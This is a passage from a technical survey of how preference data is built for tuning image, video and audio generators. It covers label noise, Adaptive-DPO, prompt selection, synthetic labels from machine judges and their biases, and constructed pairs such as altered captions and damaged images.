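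In what may be an extreme case, Bansal and colleagues created a baseline by lightly altering preferred images and using the altered copies as losers. Many copies looked almost the same as the originals. After training on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO, SDXL won only 20% of comparisons with its untuned version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 performed about as well as its untuned version, so the damage depends on the model.

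A wrong label does more harm as training goes on. Each pair's effect on the generator is weighted by σ(−m), where m is the value inside σ in the Diffusion-DPO loss. At the start, m is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. If the generator then learns to draw better hands, and m rises to 2 for pairs in which the image with the better hands won, their weight drops to 0.12. For a similar pair with its label reversed, m is −2 and the weight is 0.88, about seven times that of a correctly labeled pair.

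### Giving doubtful labels less weight

A developer can also keep every pair and reduce the influence of the suspicious ones instead of discarding them. Zhang and colleagues, whose label-reversal experiment showed how sensitive Diffusion-DPO is to reversed labels, designed Adaptive-DPO for this purpose. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn the majority pattern in their data before memorising the exceptions, which means a partly trained generator can help to spot labels that don't fit.

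The method keeps the current generator and averaged copies of its earlier versions. For each pair, it works out how strongly each copy favours the labelled winner, and computes two numbers from the results:

- c, the average disagreement with the label, which runs from 0 to 1;
- s, the variance between the copies, which is high when the generator keeps changing its verdict.

The product u = s × c measures how doubtful the label is, and the pair's weight in training is:

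weight = 1 / (1 + k × u)

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, k is 10. A pair with u = 0 keeps its full weight, one with u = 0.1 keeps half, and one with u = 0.9 keeps a tenth. A second term widens the required margin on pairs with trustworthy labels, but it raises ImageReward only from 0.41 to 0.43.

Because u is the product of the two numbers, it can be low for labels that are probably wrong. If all copies score a label equally low, s is close to zero, so u is too, and the pair keeps its weight. The measure still works on average. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels, the share of reversed labels rose steadily with u.

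On the original Pick-a-Pic v2 labels, Adaptive-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an ImageReward score of 0.43, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO. With 30% of the labels reversed, it still reached 0.31. On SDXL the gain was much smaller, from 0.87 to 0.95. Part of the large gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have little to do with bad labels. Diffusion-DPO was a weak baseline on that model, since ordinary fine-tuning on only the winning images scored 0.31.

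Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training Diffusion-DPO on the majority vote of the original human label, PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and an aesthetic score for each pair. This reached an ImageReward score of 0.32. Adaptive-DPO did better without using any outside scorer in training, even though the comparison favours the voting approach, which used ImageReward both to help choose the labels and to evaluate the result.

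All these figures come from automatic scores, some of them produced by reward models. Those models learned what most people choose, so they are bound to favour a method that gives minority choices less weight. Some minority choices are mistakes, but others reflect real differences in taste, as with the picture of the girl who used to be a cat. Adaptive-DPO cannot distinguish the two. Whether a minority taste should count for less depends on whom the generator is for.

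### When the images cost more than the labels

When a reward model or an object detector scores the images, each judgement takes almost no computing time, but the generator still has to make the images. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) argue in *SPROUT* that generation now takes most of the computing time. In their training runs, generating and scoring images took 56% of each iteration. Much of that work is wasted on groups of images with nearly equal scores. Filtering out these groups afterwards doesn't recover the time spent making them, so SPROUT chooses prompts before generating any images.

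After each iteration, SPROUT records how large an update each prompt's images caused, relative to the median prompt in the batch. A simple regression learns to predict this number from the prompt's text. The regression then scores all 50,000 prompts in the pool, including those the generator has never tried. SPROUT goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt with a probability between 0.1 and 1, depending on its predicted value. Always taking the top prompts instead led to much less variety, and one variant of the method collapsed completely in one of its three runs.

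Hu and colleagues tested SPROUT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a method related to GRPO, using 8 prompts per iteration and 24 images per prompt. The reward came from the object detector used in GenEval. SPROUT matched the final score of random prompt selection after about 44% of the iterations, and choosing the prompts added only 5–7% to the time per iteration. The speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 2.6 times across the three runs. After 100 iterations the scores were close, at 0.483 for SPROUT and 0.470 for random selection, so the benefit was mainly faster training. With twice as many prompts per iteration, or twice as many iterations, SPROUT stayed ahead on average, but the difference was no longer statistically clear.

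No person judged an image during this training. But the idea would suit human labelling better than the methods that filter Pick-a-Pic, because it selects prompts before the scoring, so each rejected prompt would save labellers' time as well as computing time. However, human votes would be noisier than a detector's scores, and a few hundred might not be enough to train the regression.

### A test that could settle it

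The two sides have not yet tested their claims with the same training methods and generators. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model, which can average out random errors over millions of votes, and tuned generators from 2025 and 2026. Most of the selection studies used Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator directly on each label, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. Reward models could benefit from more votes even if Diffusion-DPO benefits from fewer pairs.

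A fair test would start from a large pool of unjudged pairs and compare three sets of labels: 50,000 votes on pairs chosen in advance by a selection method, 50,000 votes on randomly chosen pairs, and several million votes covering the whole pool. Working with a current generator, researchers would use each set both to train a reward model and to run Diffusion-DPO, and new voters would judge the results blind. If the selected votes beat the random ones and came close to the full set, a developer with $2,500 for labels could compete with the owner of a popular website. If the selected and random votes did equally well and both fell far behind the full set, developers with large audiences would have the advantage.

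## Replacing annotators with machine judges

Even a small set of well-chosen human votes takes time to collect, so many developers use synthetic labels from a machine judge instead. The judge can be a reward model such as PickScore or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and generates written answers to questions about them.

Karthik and colleagues estimate that a dataset the size of Pick-a-Pic v2 costs about $50,000 with human labels and $200 with synthetic ones. Generating and labelling their own images took the equivalent of ten days on one A100 graphics processor, so $200 implies a rate of 83 cents an hour. That rate is low, but at $3 an hour the total would still be only $720.

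Machine judges also help when labels go out of date, because a developer can run the same program on a new generator's outputs within days. They can score prompt match, beauty and motion separately at little extra cost, whereas Video-Bench needed 36 human ratings for every video.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), which used GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as a jury, argues that a fixed judging procedure is repeatable and that human judgement is also fallible. If a machine judge matched the majority view more often than a single annotator does, it would improve on the labels in any dataset with one vote per pair.

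### Keeping the best and the worst of N outputs

The usual way to make synthetic pairs has four steps:

1. Collect prompts, or have a language model write them.
2. Generate N outputs for each prompt from different starting noise.
3. Score every output with the machine judge.
4. Keep the highest-scoring output as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and discard the rest.

Pairing only the images that the judge scores highest and lowest makes the labels more reliable than pairing images at random. Suppose that true quality and the judge's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. The judge then orders 75% of random pairs correctly, but about 89% of pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scored of four images, and about 96% with eight, because the gap in scores is wider. This takes more computing time, since eight images yield only one pair.

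### Three scores in AGFSync

An, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AGFSync*, automated every step. GPT-3.5 wrote 45,800 prompts in 12 categories, such as animals, food and cities. Gemini Pro turned each prompt into a list of questions that should all be answered yes if the image matches the prompt. The generator then made eight images per prompt, with a little random noise added to the prompt's numerical encoding to vary the images.

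Three existing models scored each image. BLIP-2, a VLM, answered the questions, and the share of yes answers became the question-answering score. CLIP measured the match between image and prompt, and VILA, a model that learned from users' comments on pictures, rated the aesthetics. With each score on a scale from 0 to 100, the total is:

total = 0.35 × question answering + 0.55 × CLIP + 0.10 × aesthetics

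CLIP has the largest weight in the total score but probably doesn't affect it the most. CLIP scores averaged about 27 in the team's tests, and images for the same prompt tend to score within a few points of each other. A 2-point difference in CLIP score changes the total by 1.1, while one missed question out of ten changes it by 3.5.

An and colleagues tuned three older generators on the resulting pairs with Diffusion-DPO and tested them on TIFA, a benchmark with 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions.

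| Generator | Question answering, before and after | Aesthetics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.6 → 77.9 | 44.6 → 47.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.1 → 78.7 | 48.0 → 49.1 |
| SDXL | 82.0 → 83.3 | 60.9 → 65.2 |

Combining the scores seems to matter. Labelling the pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by question answering alone lowered the aesthetic score to 45.7, and labelling them by aesthetics alone lowered the question-answering score to 76.8. Using all three scores together gave the best result on every measure.

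The models that chose the training pairs also graded the tuned generators, which weakens these results. An and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 Vision as another judge, and it preferred the tuned SDXL to the original in 62% of comparisons. They then checked GPT-4 Vision against 58 graduate students, who agreed with it 78% of the time on overall preference. But the students saw only nine pairs, and GPT-4 Vision had preferred the AGFSync image in all nine, so the check could not show how often it wrongly prefers the original.

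### Ranking images from four generators

Karthik and colleagues changed the pipeline to use images from four generators (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade) instead of one, and to keep the whole ranking instead of only the best and worst images. They generated about 240,000 images from 58,000 Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts. Five scoring models each compared every image with the other three for its prompt, giving 15 comparisons per image. An image's score φ is the share of these comparisons it won.

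Their training method, RankDPO, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to all six pairs in a ranking of four, and gives each pair a weight:

weight = |2^φ(i) − 2^φ(j)| × |1/log(1 + rank of i) − 1/log(1 + rank of j)|

Suppose the four images won 14, 9, 5 and 2 of their contests. Pairing the best image with the worst then gets about 40 times the weight of pairing the third with the fourth. RankDPO can therefore use the close pairs without letting them dominate.

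The most informative experiment compares different labels for tuning SDXL. The prompt-following score comes from DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts.

| Training data for SDXL | Prompt following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| New images, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 images, human labels | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| New images, labels from HPSv2.1 alone | 78.04 | 0.83 |
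| New images, labels from all five models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| The same, with RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 |

The synthetic labels beat the human ones, but the images also differ, with those in Pick-a-Pic v2 coming from weaker generators at lower resolution. Even random labels on the new images produced about a quarter of the gain that the five models' labels did. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the images would require human labels for the new images. In a user study on 450 prompts, people preferred the RankDPO model to the version of SDXL tuned on human labels, which is good evidence for the dataset as a whole.

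Synthetic labels also improved a model already trained on human preferences. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had gone through DPO on 3 million of them, and RankDPO then raised its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.74.

However, the $200 price does not include the human labels used to train at least three of the five scoring models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 were trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices that other teams had collected. Such models already exist for images, but developers working in a medium without them would have to pay for human labels first or rely on a general VLM.

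### VideoDPO

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to video in *VideoDPO*. They generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts and paired the best with the worst according to their own score, OmniScore, which combines ratings of single frames, motion and consistency between frames, and the match with the prompt. The 10,000 pairs in this widely used dataset therefore contain no direct human judgements.

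Pairs with unusual scores count for more in training:

weight = (β / √(p(w) × p(l)))^α

Here p(w) and p(l) are the shares of all videos that score about the same as the winner and the loser, β is a constant, and α sets how strongly rarity counts. Very high and very low scores are rare, so a pair with one of each gets a large weight. But the weight depends on rarity, not on the gap between the two scores, so two almost equally good videos can also get a large weight if few others score as high.

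Tuning raised the VBench total of VideoCrafter2 from 80.44 to 81.93, of T2V-Turbo from 80.95 to 81.80, and of CogVideo from 79.30 to 79.80. Although VideoCrafter2's total rose, only some of its component scores improved. Its score for showing the right scene rose from 55.29 to 71.07, but its score for the amount of movement fell from 42.50 to 32.64 and its score for smooth motion from 97.73 to 92.18. Liu and colleagues modelled OmniScore on VBench, so the evaluation favours the same qualities as the training labels. VideoCrafter2's PickScore, which was not used for labelling, was 20.65 both before and after tuning.

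One result goes against the advice to train on a small selection of pairs. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 25% of pairs with the smallest differences, the VBench total fell to 81.42, and when they dropped 75% it fell to 80.08, below the untuned model. They suspect the loss of prompts caused the decline, because each prompt had only one pair.

### How often machine judges agree with people

Pham and colleagues compared synthetic labels with the original human ones on two sets of 5,000 pairs. Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, matched the human label on about 83% of the pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and about 93% of those from HPDv2. CLIP matched it on about 50% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs, no better than chance.

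Qwen2.5-VL's 83% agreement with people is higher than the agreement measured between people, but it was measured on filtered pairs. Two ImageReward annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and friends and colleagues of the *Pick-a-Pic* team predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy. Pham and colleagues had ranked all the pairs with PickScore and kept only the top 5,000 from each dataset, which removed many ambiguous ones. People would also agree more often on the pairs that were left. If annotators went against the majority as often as ImageReward's seem to have, even a perfect judge of the majority view would match a single vote only 78% of the time, so 83% is possible only because the remaining pairs are easier or their labels cleaner.

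Benchmarks from 2026 show that how well machine judges can replace annotators depends on the task. *Loupe* (2026) and *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) describe AI agents that help produce videos, and test judges on pairs of one video from the agent and one from an ordinary generator. *AxE* (2026) tests a judge of events in videos. *TASTE* (2026) compares the judgments of six open VLMs with designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and VLMs decide which of two images expresses a value more strongly, or whether they are about equal.

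| Benchmark | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Loupe* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% of 300 video pairs |
| *AxE* | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 87% of 578 event pairs |
| *VideoGen-Agent* | The VLM that gave the training reward | 72% to 100%, depending on the category |
| *TASTE* | Six open VLMs | 51% to 54% |
| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | Majority of three VLMs | 22 of the 30 pairs in which people saw a difference |

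High agreement between the judge and people may only mean that the pairs were easy. In the two human evaluations in *VideoGen-Agent*, raters preferred the agent's video in 84.3% and 88% of judgements, so a judge that always chose the agent's video would agree with them most of the time. The lowest agreement, 72%, was for videos showing how to carry out a procedure, where the judge needs specialist knowledge.

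*WorldReasonBench* (2026) could provide a harder test, with about 6,000 pairs of videos from 11 generators. Fifteen trained annotators rated each video for reasoning, consistency over time and beauty, and a formula weighting these at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 converted the ratings into preferences. Different weights would reverse some of the labels, so a judge could assess every video correctly and still disagree with the benchmark.

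Agreement also depends on which quality is being rated. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), VLM ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57 for coherent content and 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, about as high as the correlations between two people. But the VLM gave overly high ratings to images with visible defects such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. A developer might reasonably use a machine to check whether an image matches its prompt and people to spot defects.

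Some judges' verdicts depend heavily on the order of the images. In *TASTE*, this was true of between 44% and 87% of verdicts, with the judge choosing the same position after the two images were swapped. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter VLM pick the best of several images for 300 prompts. It chose the first image in 49% of calls, against 28% by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of prompts when the images were reordered. An 8-billion-parameter judge had almost no such bias.

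One remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the responses in different orders, and keep only the consistent verdicts. This helped a lot with Seo's smaller judge but mostly discarded good decisions with the larger one, so developers have to test the remedy again whenever they change the judge.

### Why systematic bias does more harm than random error

A preference for the first image is fairly harmless if the program shuffles the images, because position is then unrelated to what they show. Most of the errors average out over many pairs, as they do with careless votes on Arena, but errors from a bias about the images' content do not.

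Pham and colleagues found a bias in Qwen2.5-VL. It favours images with coherent content and a consistent style, and often gives too little weight to photorealism, even when the prompt asks for it with terms such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed". People care more about the photographic look and tolerate a missing stylistic detail.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs set a photorealistic image against a stylised one, and that people prefer the photorealistic image in all 200. Two judges could both agree with people on 83% of the 1,000 pairs and still have opposite effects:

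- A judge with random errors picks the photorealistic image in about 166 of the 200 pairs. The generator learns to make photorealistic images, only a little more slowly.
- A judge with a bias towards stylised images gets the other 800 pairs right but picks the stylised image in 170 of the 200. The generator learns to avoid photorealism, and more labels from the same judge only strengthen the lesson.

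An agreement figure alone therefore can't tell a developer whether a judge is safe to train on.

Keeping the best and worst of N makes this worse. In the calculation above, the judge's errors varied as much as true quality did. If those errors come from a bias towards a visible style, the judge's top choice from eight images is better than its bottom choice in about 96% of pairs, and also has more of that style in about 96% of pairs. Training then pushes the generator towards the style as strongly as towards quality.

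In a blind test with about 20 raters, Pham and colleagues compared a model trained on 5,000 human labels with one trained on 1,250 human labels and 3,750 ordinary synthetic labels from Qwen2.5-VL. Excluding ties, raters preferred the model trained only on human labels in 56.3% of comparisons overall and in 58.6% for prompt following. That is a modest loss for using 75% fewer human labels, and the team reduces it by using the remaining human labels to correct bias in the synthetic ones.

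Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, three VLMs agreed with each other on 74% of verdicts, while human annotators agreed on only 54%. This consistency would have been a misleading sign of quality, because the VLMs matched the human majority poorly. The best single VLM, Gemini, reached a kappa of 0.30 against that majority, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of all three VLMs reached only 0.15.

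*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that VLMs often overlook the same flaws in images, even when they come from different model families. In its tests, a VLM picked the best of 16 images from an untuned generator, and other judges compared the pick with a single image from a generator tuned by reinforcement learning. Because best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring image, it tends to select images with flaws that the picker overlooks. Three VLM judges from two model families accepted far more of the wrong images among the VLM's picks than among the tuned generator's images, so they reported a smaller gap between the two methods than people did.

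Judges trained on human choices have biases of their own. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that image reward models inevitably absorb their annotators' cultural and stylistic preferences. Human labels have this problem too, but tastes vary as new annotators are added, while a popular reward model repeats one group's tastes in every dataset it labels.

### Pairs with no real winner

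Best-of-N selection always returns a winner and a loser, even if all N outputs are equally good. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 16,000 samples that Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both generates and interprets images, had produced and scored itself. For each prompt, the model answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each image. Its score on a question was the probability it gave to "yes" minus the probability it gave to "no", and an image passed if the score was above zero.

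The team calls a pair preference-ambiguous if both images pass and fail the same questions. A preference-false pair is an extreme case in which both images pass every question or both fail every one. This happens when a prompt is so easy that the generator always gets it right, or so hard that it never does.

Suppose two images of a red cube on a blue table pass all three questions about the cube, the table and their positions. The judge's confidence scores are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90 for the first image, an average of 0.90, and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.86 for the second, an average of 0.87. Best-of-N therefore labels the first image the winner and the second the loser. Diffusion-DPO or a similar method then trains the generator away from a correct picture because its average confidence score was slightly lower.

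Ambiguous pairs were common in every category of prompt that Oh and colleagues examined. Their method largely avoids them by generating the losing image from an altered prompt. However, the definition of ambiguity depends only on the answers to the questions, and two images with identical answers can still differ in beauty. A label based on that difference would be meaningful, so the finding applies mainly to datasets meant to train a generator to follow prompts.

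People report such ties more often than machines do. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, and the VLM majority for only 5. A developer who lets VLMs declare ties will therefore get many preference labels on pairs that people would have called ties. Requiring a minimum gap between scores would remove some of these pairs, but as the VideoDPO experiment showed, it can also remove prompts that the generator needs.

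### More reliable judges for video

Judging video is harder, partly because the human ratings used to train the judges are unreliable. Zhai and colleagues checked how often Video-Bench's four annotators agreed, counting a video's ratings as consistent if all four were the same or if only one differed, by no more than one point. The ratings were inconsistent for 28.8% of the samples on how well the action matched the prompt, and for 42.9% on motion quality.

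They train a scoring model on only the consistent ratings and replace the inconsistent ones with its scores. They then train a reward model on the full set. This model predicts a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and part of its loss is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be shifted to match another. The target for each video is a single corrected score, so the loss pulls the whole predicted range towards that score. The method therefore discards disagreement between annotators, although it could have tried to learn from it.

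On pairs without ties, the corrected ratings raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.3% for action and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion. The test used only about 100 pairs, and these gains would correspond to two more correct answers out of 66 for action and one more for motion. The evidence from tuned generators is somewhat stronger. Replacing a reward model trained on the raw ratings with the corrected one raised the average of seven automatic measures by 1.4 to 2.1 points for Wan2.1, CogVideoX and ModelScope, although CogVideoX and ModelScope became slightly worse at keeping the subject consistent.

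Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, try to make the judge itself more careful. They argue that a VLM asked for an overall score looks at the most obvious features, misses brief actions and local defects, and then writes a justification to fit the score. Their procedure makes it check specific points first, with a different checklist for each of three qualities:

- For instruction following, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no requirements and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A VLM checks them against the video, and the score is the weighted share that it can confirm.
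- For world coherence, a VLM that has not seen the prompt lists the objects and actions in the video. A language model writes questions about each one, such as whether its shape stays plausible, and consults the prompt only to allow for intended fantasy or unusual styles.
- For perceptual quality, a VLM works through a fixed list of common defects, such as blur and flicker.

If a prompt has requirements with importance 5, 3 and 2, and the video fails the one rated 3, the video scores 7/10 for instruction following. The program then converts this score to a grade from 1 to 5.

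Running several large models on every video takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues did it once, for 29,348 videos. They turned the results into 88,044 training examples, each with a written analysis and a grade, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, FIRM-Video-8B, to produce both in one step. They tested it on 750 grades that human experts had given to 250 other videos.

| Judge | Average error, all three qualities | Average error, world coherence |
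|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (the model before training) | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| FIRM-Video-8B | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The general models make large errors. If the five grades were equally common, a judge that gave every video a 3 would have an average error of 1.2, which is better than Qwen3-VL-8B and almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The general models' grades still contain some information about quality, because they rise and fall with the experts' grades. Much of the error may come from grading too high or too low overall, which matters less for making pairs, where only the order of the videos counts.

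On MJ-Bench-Video, which tests that order, FIRM-Video-8B scored 27.8 for overall preference, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33.1. A version built on another base model scored 31.1. The large lead in the table therefore doesn't show that FIRM-Video-8B would label preference pairs better than Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues also used the judge to pick the best of eight videos from three generators. The picks' VBench totals were 1.1 to 2.0 points higher than those of random videos, and 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than those of the best rival judge's picks. However, for each VBench measure they selected videos by the most relevant of the judge's three grades, so no single set of videos achieved these totals. They have not yet trained a generator on the judge's scores. That would be a harder test than choosing among eight videos, because over thousands of training steps a generator can learn to produce defects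 that the judge misses.

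## Building pairs whose better member is known in advance

A machine judge can make mistakes when deciding which of two finished outputs is better. A developer can avoid this decision by making one output worse on purpose. For example, if a program blurs a good photograph, the sharp version should be preferred. Such a pair takes little effort to make, and Diffusion-DPO can train on it like any other pair.

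A constructed preference pair is useful only if the member labelled worse really is worse and the difference between the two resembles a mistake the generator makes. Without that resemblance, training targets a fault the generator doesn't have. Researchers have built such pairs by rewriting captions, damaging good images, repairing flawed ones and pairing photographs with generated images.

### Changing the caption

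Writing a wrong caption is easier than making a worse image. In Text Preference Optimization (TPO), Cheng Xian and colleagues start from images with accurate captions and use the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to change one element of each caption. For example, "three trees" might become "five trees", or "inside" become "outside". Each training example then consists of an image, its accurate caption and the altered version.

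DPO now has to compare captions instead of images, which changes the derivation of the loss. Call the image x, the matching caption c and the mismatched caption c′. The Bradley-Terry model gives:

P(c beats c′) = σ(r(c, x) − r(c′, x))

The implied reward r(c, x) depends on how probable the caption is given the image, but an image generator works the other way round and models the image given the caption. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

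p(c | x) = p(x | c) × p(c) / p(x)

The captions come from a fixed dataset, so p(c) is the same for the tuned and the reference model and drops out of their ratio. The reward becomes:

r(c, x) = β × log(tuned p(x | c) / reference p(x | c)) − β × log(tuned p(x) / reference p(x)) + a constant for the image

The last two terms depend only on the image. Both captions share that image, so these terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. With denoising errors in place of probabilities, the loss is:

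loss = −log σ( −β × [ (E(c) − R(c)) − (E(c′) − R(c′)) ] )

E and R are again the errors of the tuned and reference models. The formula looks like Diffusion-DPO's, but all four errors come from the same noisy image, and only the caption given to the network differs.

Suppose β is 5,000, as in the experiments, and tuning lowers the error by 0.0001 with the matching caption and raises it by 0.0003 with the mismatched one. The bracket is −0.0004, the value inside σ is 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If the model instead gets better at this kind of picture and both errors fall by 0.0003, the bracket is 0 and the loss stays at 0.69. TPO therefore trains the generator to follow the caption, but does not directly reward better-looking pictures.

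The model can also lower this loss by denoising a good image badly whenever the caption is wrong. In early runs this ruined the generator's output after several hundred steps. Cheng Xian and colleagues fixed this with a cap, so that once the error with the wrong caption exceeds the reference model's by a set amount, raising it further no longer reduces the loss.

They tested TPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on a large set of captioned images from DALL·E 3, a much stronger generator, and then applied TPO to 100,000 of those images. For comparison, they trained with Diffusion-DPO on pairs that had a DALL·E 3 image as the winner and a separately generated image as the loser. The table averages win rates against the untuned model on PickScore, CLIP, HPSv2 and ImageReward, using prompts from HPDv2.

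| Second stage of training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on DALL·E 3 images only) | 70.0% |
| Loser: image for the altered caption, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.9% |
| Loser: image for the altered caption, from the fine-tuned model | 65.2% |
| Loser: image for the original caption, from the fine-tuned model | 63.6% |
| Loser: the altered caption itself, with the same image (TPO) | 75.1% |

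TPO was the only one of these second stages that helped, but most of its lead over the untuned model came from the DALL·E 3 images, since fine-tuning on them alone had already reached 70%. A developer of a leading generator has no stronger model to supply such images.

A second experiment used winning images from Pick-a-Pic instead. On the dataset's own test prompts, TPO averaged 71%, compared with 66% for Diffusion-DPO and 73% for ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. TPO had the best CLIP score of the three, which fits its focus on captions. People had picked the winning images, although the paper describes this version as free of human annotation.

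Some edits help more than others. Leaving out object edits reduced the CLIP win rate from 57.3% to 55.6%, while leaving out spatial edits improved some scores for the KTO-based version. Cheng Xian and colleagues suspect that words such as "left" are ambiguous when the viewpoint is unclear. An edited caption can also remain true. For example, Gemini is allowed to add descriptive adjectives, and a picture of an old castle may still match "a weathered old castle".

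### Generating the loser from an altered prompt

OSPO, the method that Oh and colleagues designed to avoid ambiguous pairs, also alters prompts but generates a new image for each version. The base model, Janus-Pro, does every step itself:

1. It writes a prompt, such as "a blue house and a purple cat".
2. It alters the prompt by replacing details ("a green house and a yellow cat"), swapping them ("a purple house and a blue cat") or dropping an object ("a blue house").
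3. It adds the same background details to both prompts, so that the two images differ mainly in the objects.
4. It generates an image from each prompt. By default it makes three such pairs per original prompt.
5. It answers yes-or-no questions about each image, based on the original prompt.

The program discards a pair if the intended winner's average score is below 0.6 or if the intended loser passes every question. Of the remaining pairs, it keeps the one whose winner scores highest. OSPO still needs a judge, but only to detect pairs that were not built as intended.

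The team produced 20,000 training samples from 25,000 prompts in about 18 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Training took another two hours and used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, with extra weight on the parts of the image that show the objects. The team also added an ordinary training loss on the winners. Without it, the GenEval score stayed at about its original level.

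For the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the score for attributes such as colour and shape on the benchmark T2I-CompBench++ rose from 0.418 to 0.756. The score reached 0.716 with no filtering or selection of pairs, so the altered prompts account for most of the gain. It reached only 0.641 when the added background details were left out and the rest of the method was kept.

OSPO's training data copied the prompt formats of the benchmark that showed the large gain. Gains were smaller on benchmarks with other prompts, from 0.80 to 0.83 on GenEval and from 83.8 to 85.6 on DPG-Bench. However, in a study with 20 people and 27 prompts, participants rated OSPO's images higher than the original model's for correct objects, correct attributes and image quality.

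A model that checks its own work might approve its own mistakes. Oh and colleagues compared Janus-Pro's answers with those of a stronger model, InternVL3.5-14B, and the two agreed 87% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, on questions about layout. Using the stronger model as the filter made almost no difference to the tuned generator: the attribute score was the same, and the GenEval score was 0.824 instead of 0.830. Self-checking seems safe here, probably because the altered prompt has already determined which image should be preferred.

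*Tango 2* (2024) takes a similar approach to audio. It tunes Tango, a text-to-audio diffusion model, on 15,025 preference pairs from the Audio-alpaca dataset. Altered prompts suit sound well because they can change the order of events as well as the events themselves. "A dog barks, then a door slams" and "a door slams, then a dog barks" describe the same two sounds, but only one matches a given recording. Baton, another text-to-audio method, instead relies on human annotators to mark whether each clip matches its text.

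### Damaging an image that people preferred

Caption changes mainly teach a generator to follow prompts. To teach visual quality, Bansal and colleagues damage the image instead. Their method, PrefLens, takes the 7,459 winners from Open Image Preferences and makes 100 damaged copies of each. Every copy goes through a random sequence of 3 to 11 operations, drawn from 15 in three groups:

- changes to colour and tone, such as noise or swapped colour channels;
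- changes to shape, such as shearing or swirling part of the picture;
- loss of detail, such as blur, pixelation or heavy JPEG compression.

That produces about 746,000 potential losers. Many barely differ from the original, and others are near-copies of each other. PrefLens scores every image with ImageReward and an aesthetic model and treats the two scores as coordinates on a map. Suppose the original is at (1.0, 6.0) and has five damaged copies:

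| Copy | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, faint noise | 0.9 | 5.8 | 0.22 |
| B, blurred | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.71 |
| C, blurred slightly more | 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.85 |
| D, twisted | −0.5 | 5.6 | 1.55 |
| E, pixelated | 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.12 |

Margin filtering removes every copy closer to the original than 0.5, so A drops out. PrefLens then groups the remaining copies into clusters and keeps the same share of each. Suppose B, C, D and E form one cluster and the share is 75%, so PrefLens keeps three of the four. Max-min selection picks the three whose closest two members are as far apart as possible. In any set with both B and C, the smallest distance is 0.14. In C, D and E it is 0.92, and in B, D and E it is 1.00, so PrefLens keeps B, D and E.

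The filter checks how far a copy is from the original but not which one scores higher, so a copy that scores well above the original passes as easily as one that scores well below it. A copy could score higher because one of the operations changes the contrast by a factor of 0.8 to 1.6, which might improve a flat picture. In practice, the filter made the labels more reliable, and people usually preferred the original in a check of 500 pairs.

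Bansal and colleagues tested the selection by training with Diffusion-DPO on all the copies and on a random subset. The table shows win rates against the untuned model on two scores not used to choose the copies.

| Damaged copies used as losers | Stable Diffusion 1.5: PickScore / HPSv2 | SDXL: PickScore / HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.8% / 66.6% | 65.2% / 84.6% |
| Random subset | 63.2% / 68.0% | 61.2% / 80.0% |
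| PrefLens selection | 71.0% / 72.4% | 69.6% / 87.6% |

Careful selection improved every reported score, but randomly selected damage also produced a clear gain. With the training method DSPO on SDXL, random selection came within 2.5 points of PrefLens on the average of five scores.

In other ablations, combining all three groups of operations usually worked best, and on SDXL, loss of detail alone did noticeably worse. Varying the strength of the damage worked better than always using the weakest or strongest setting. A margin of 0.5 did better than 0.1 or 1.0, which suggests that losers can be too similar to the winner, but that a strict filter also removes useful ones.

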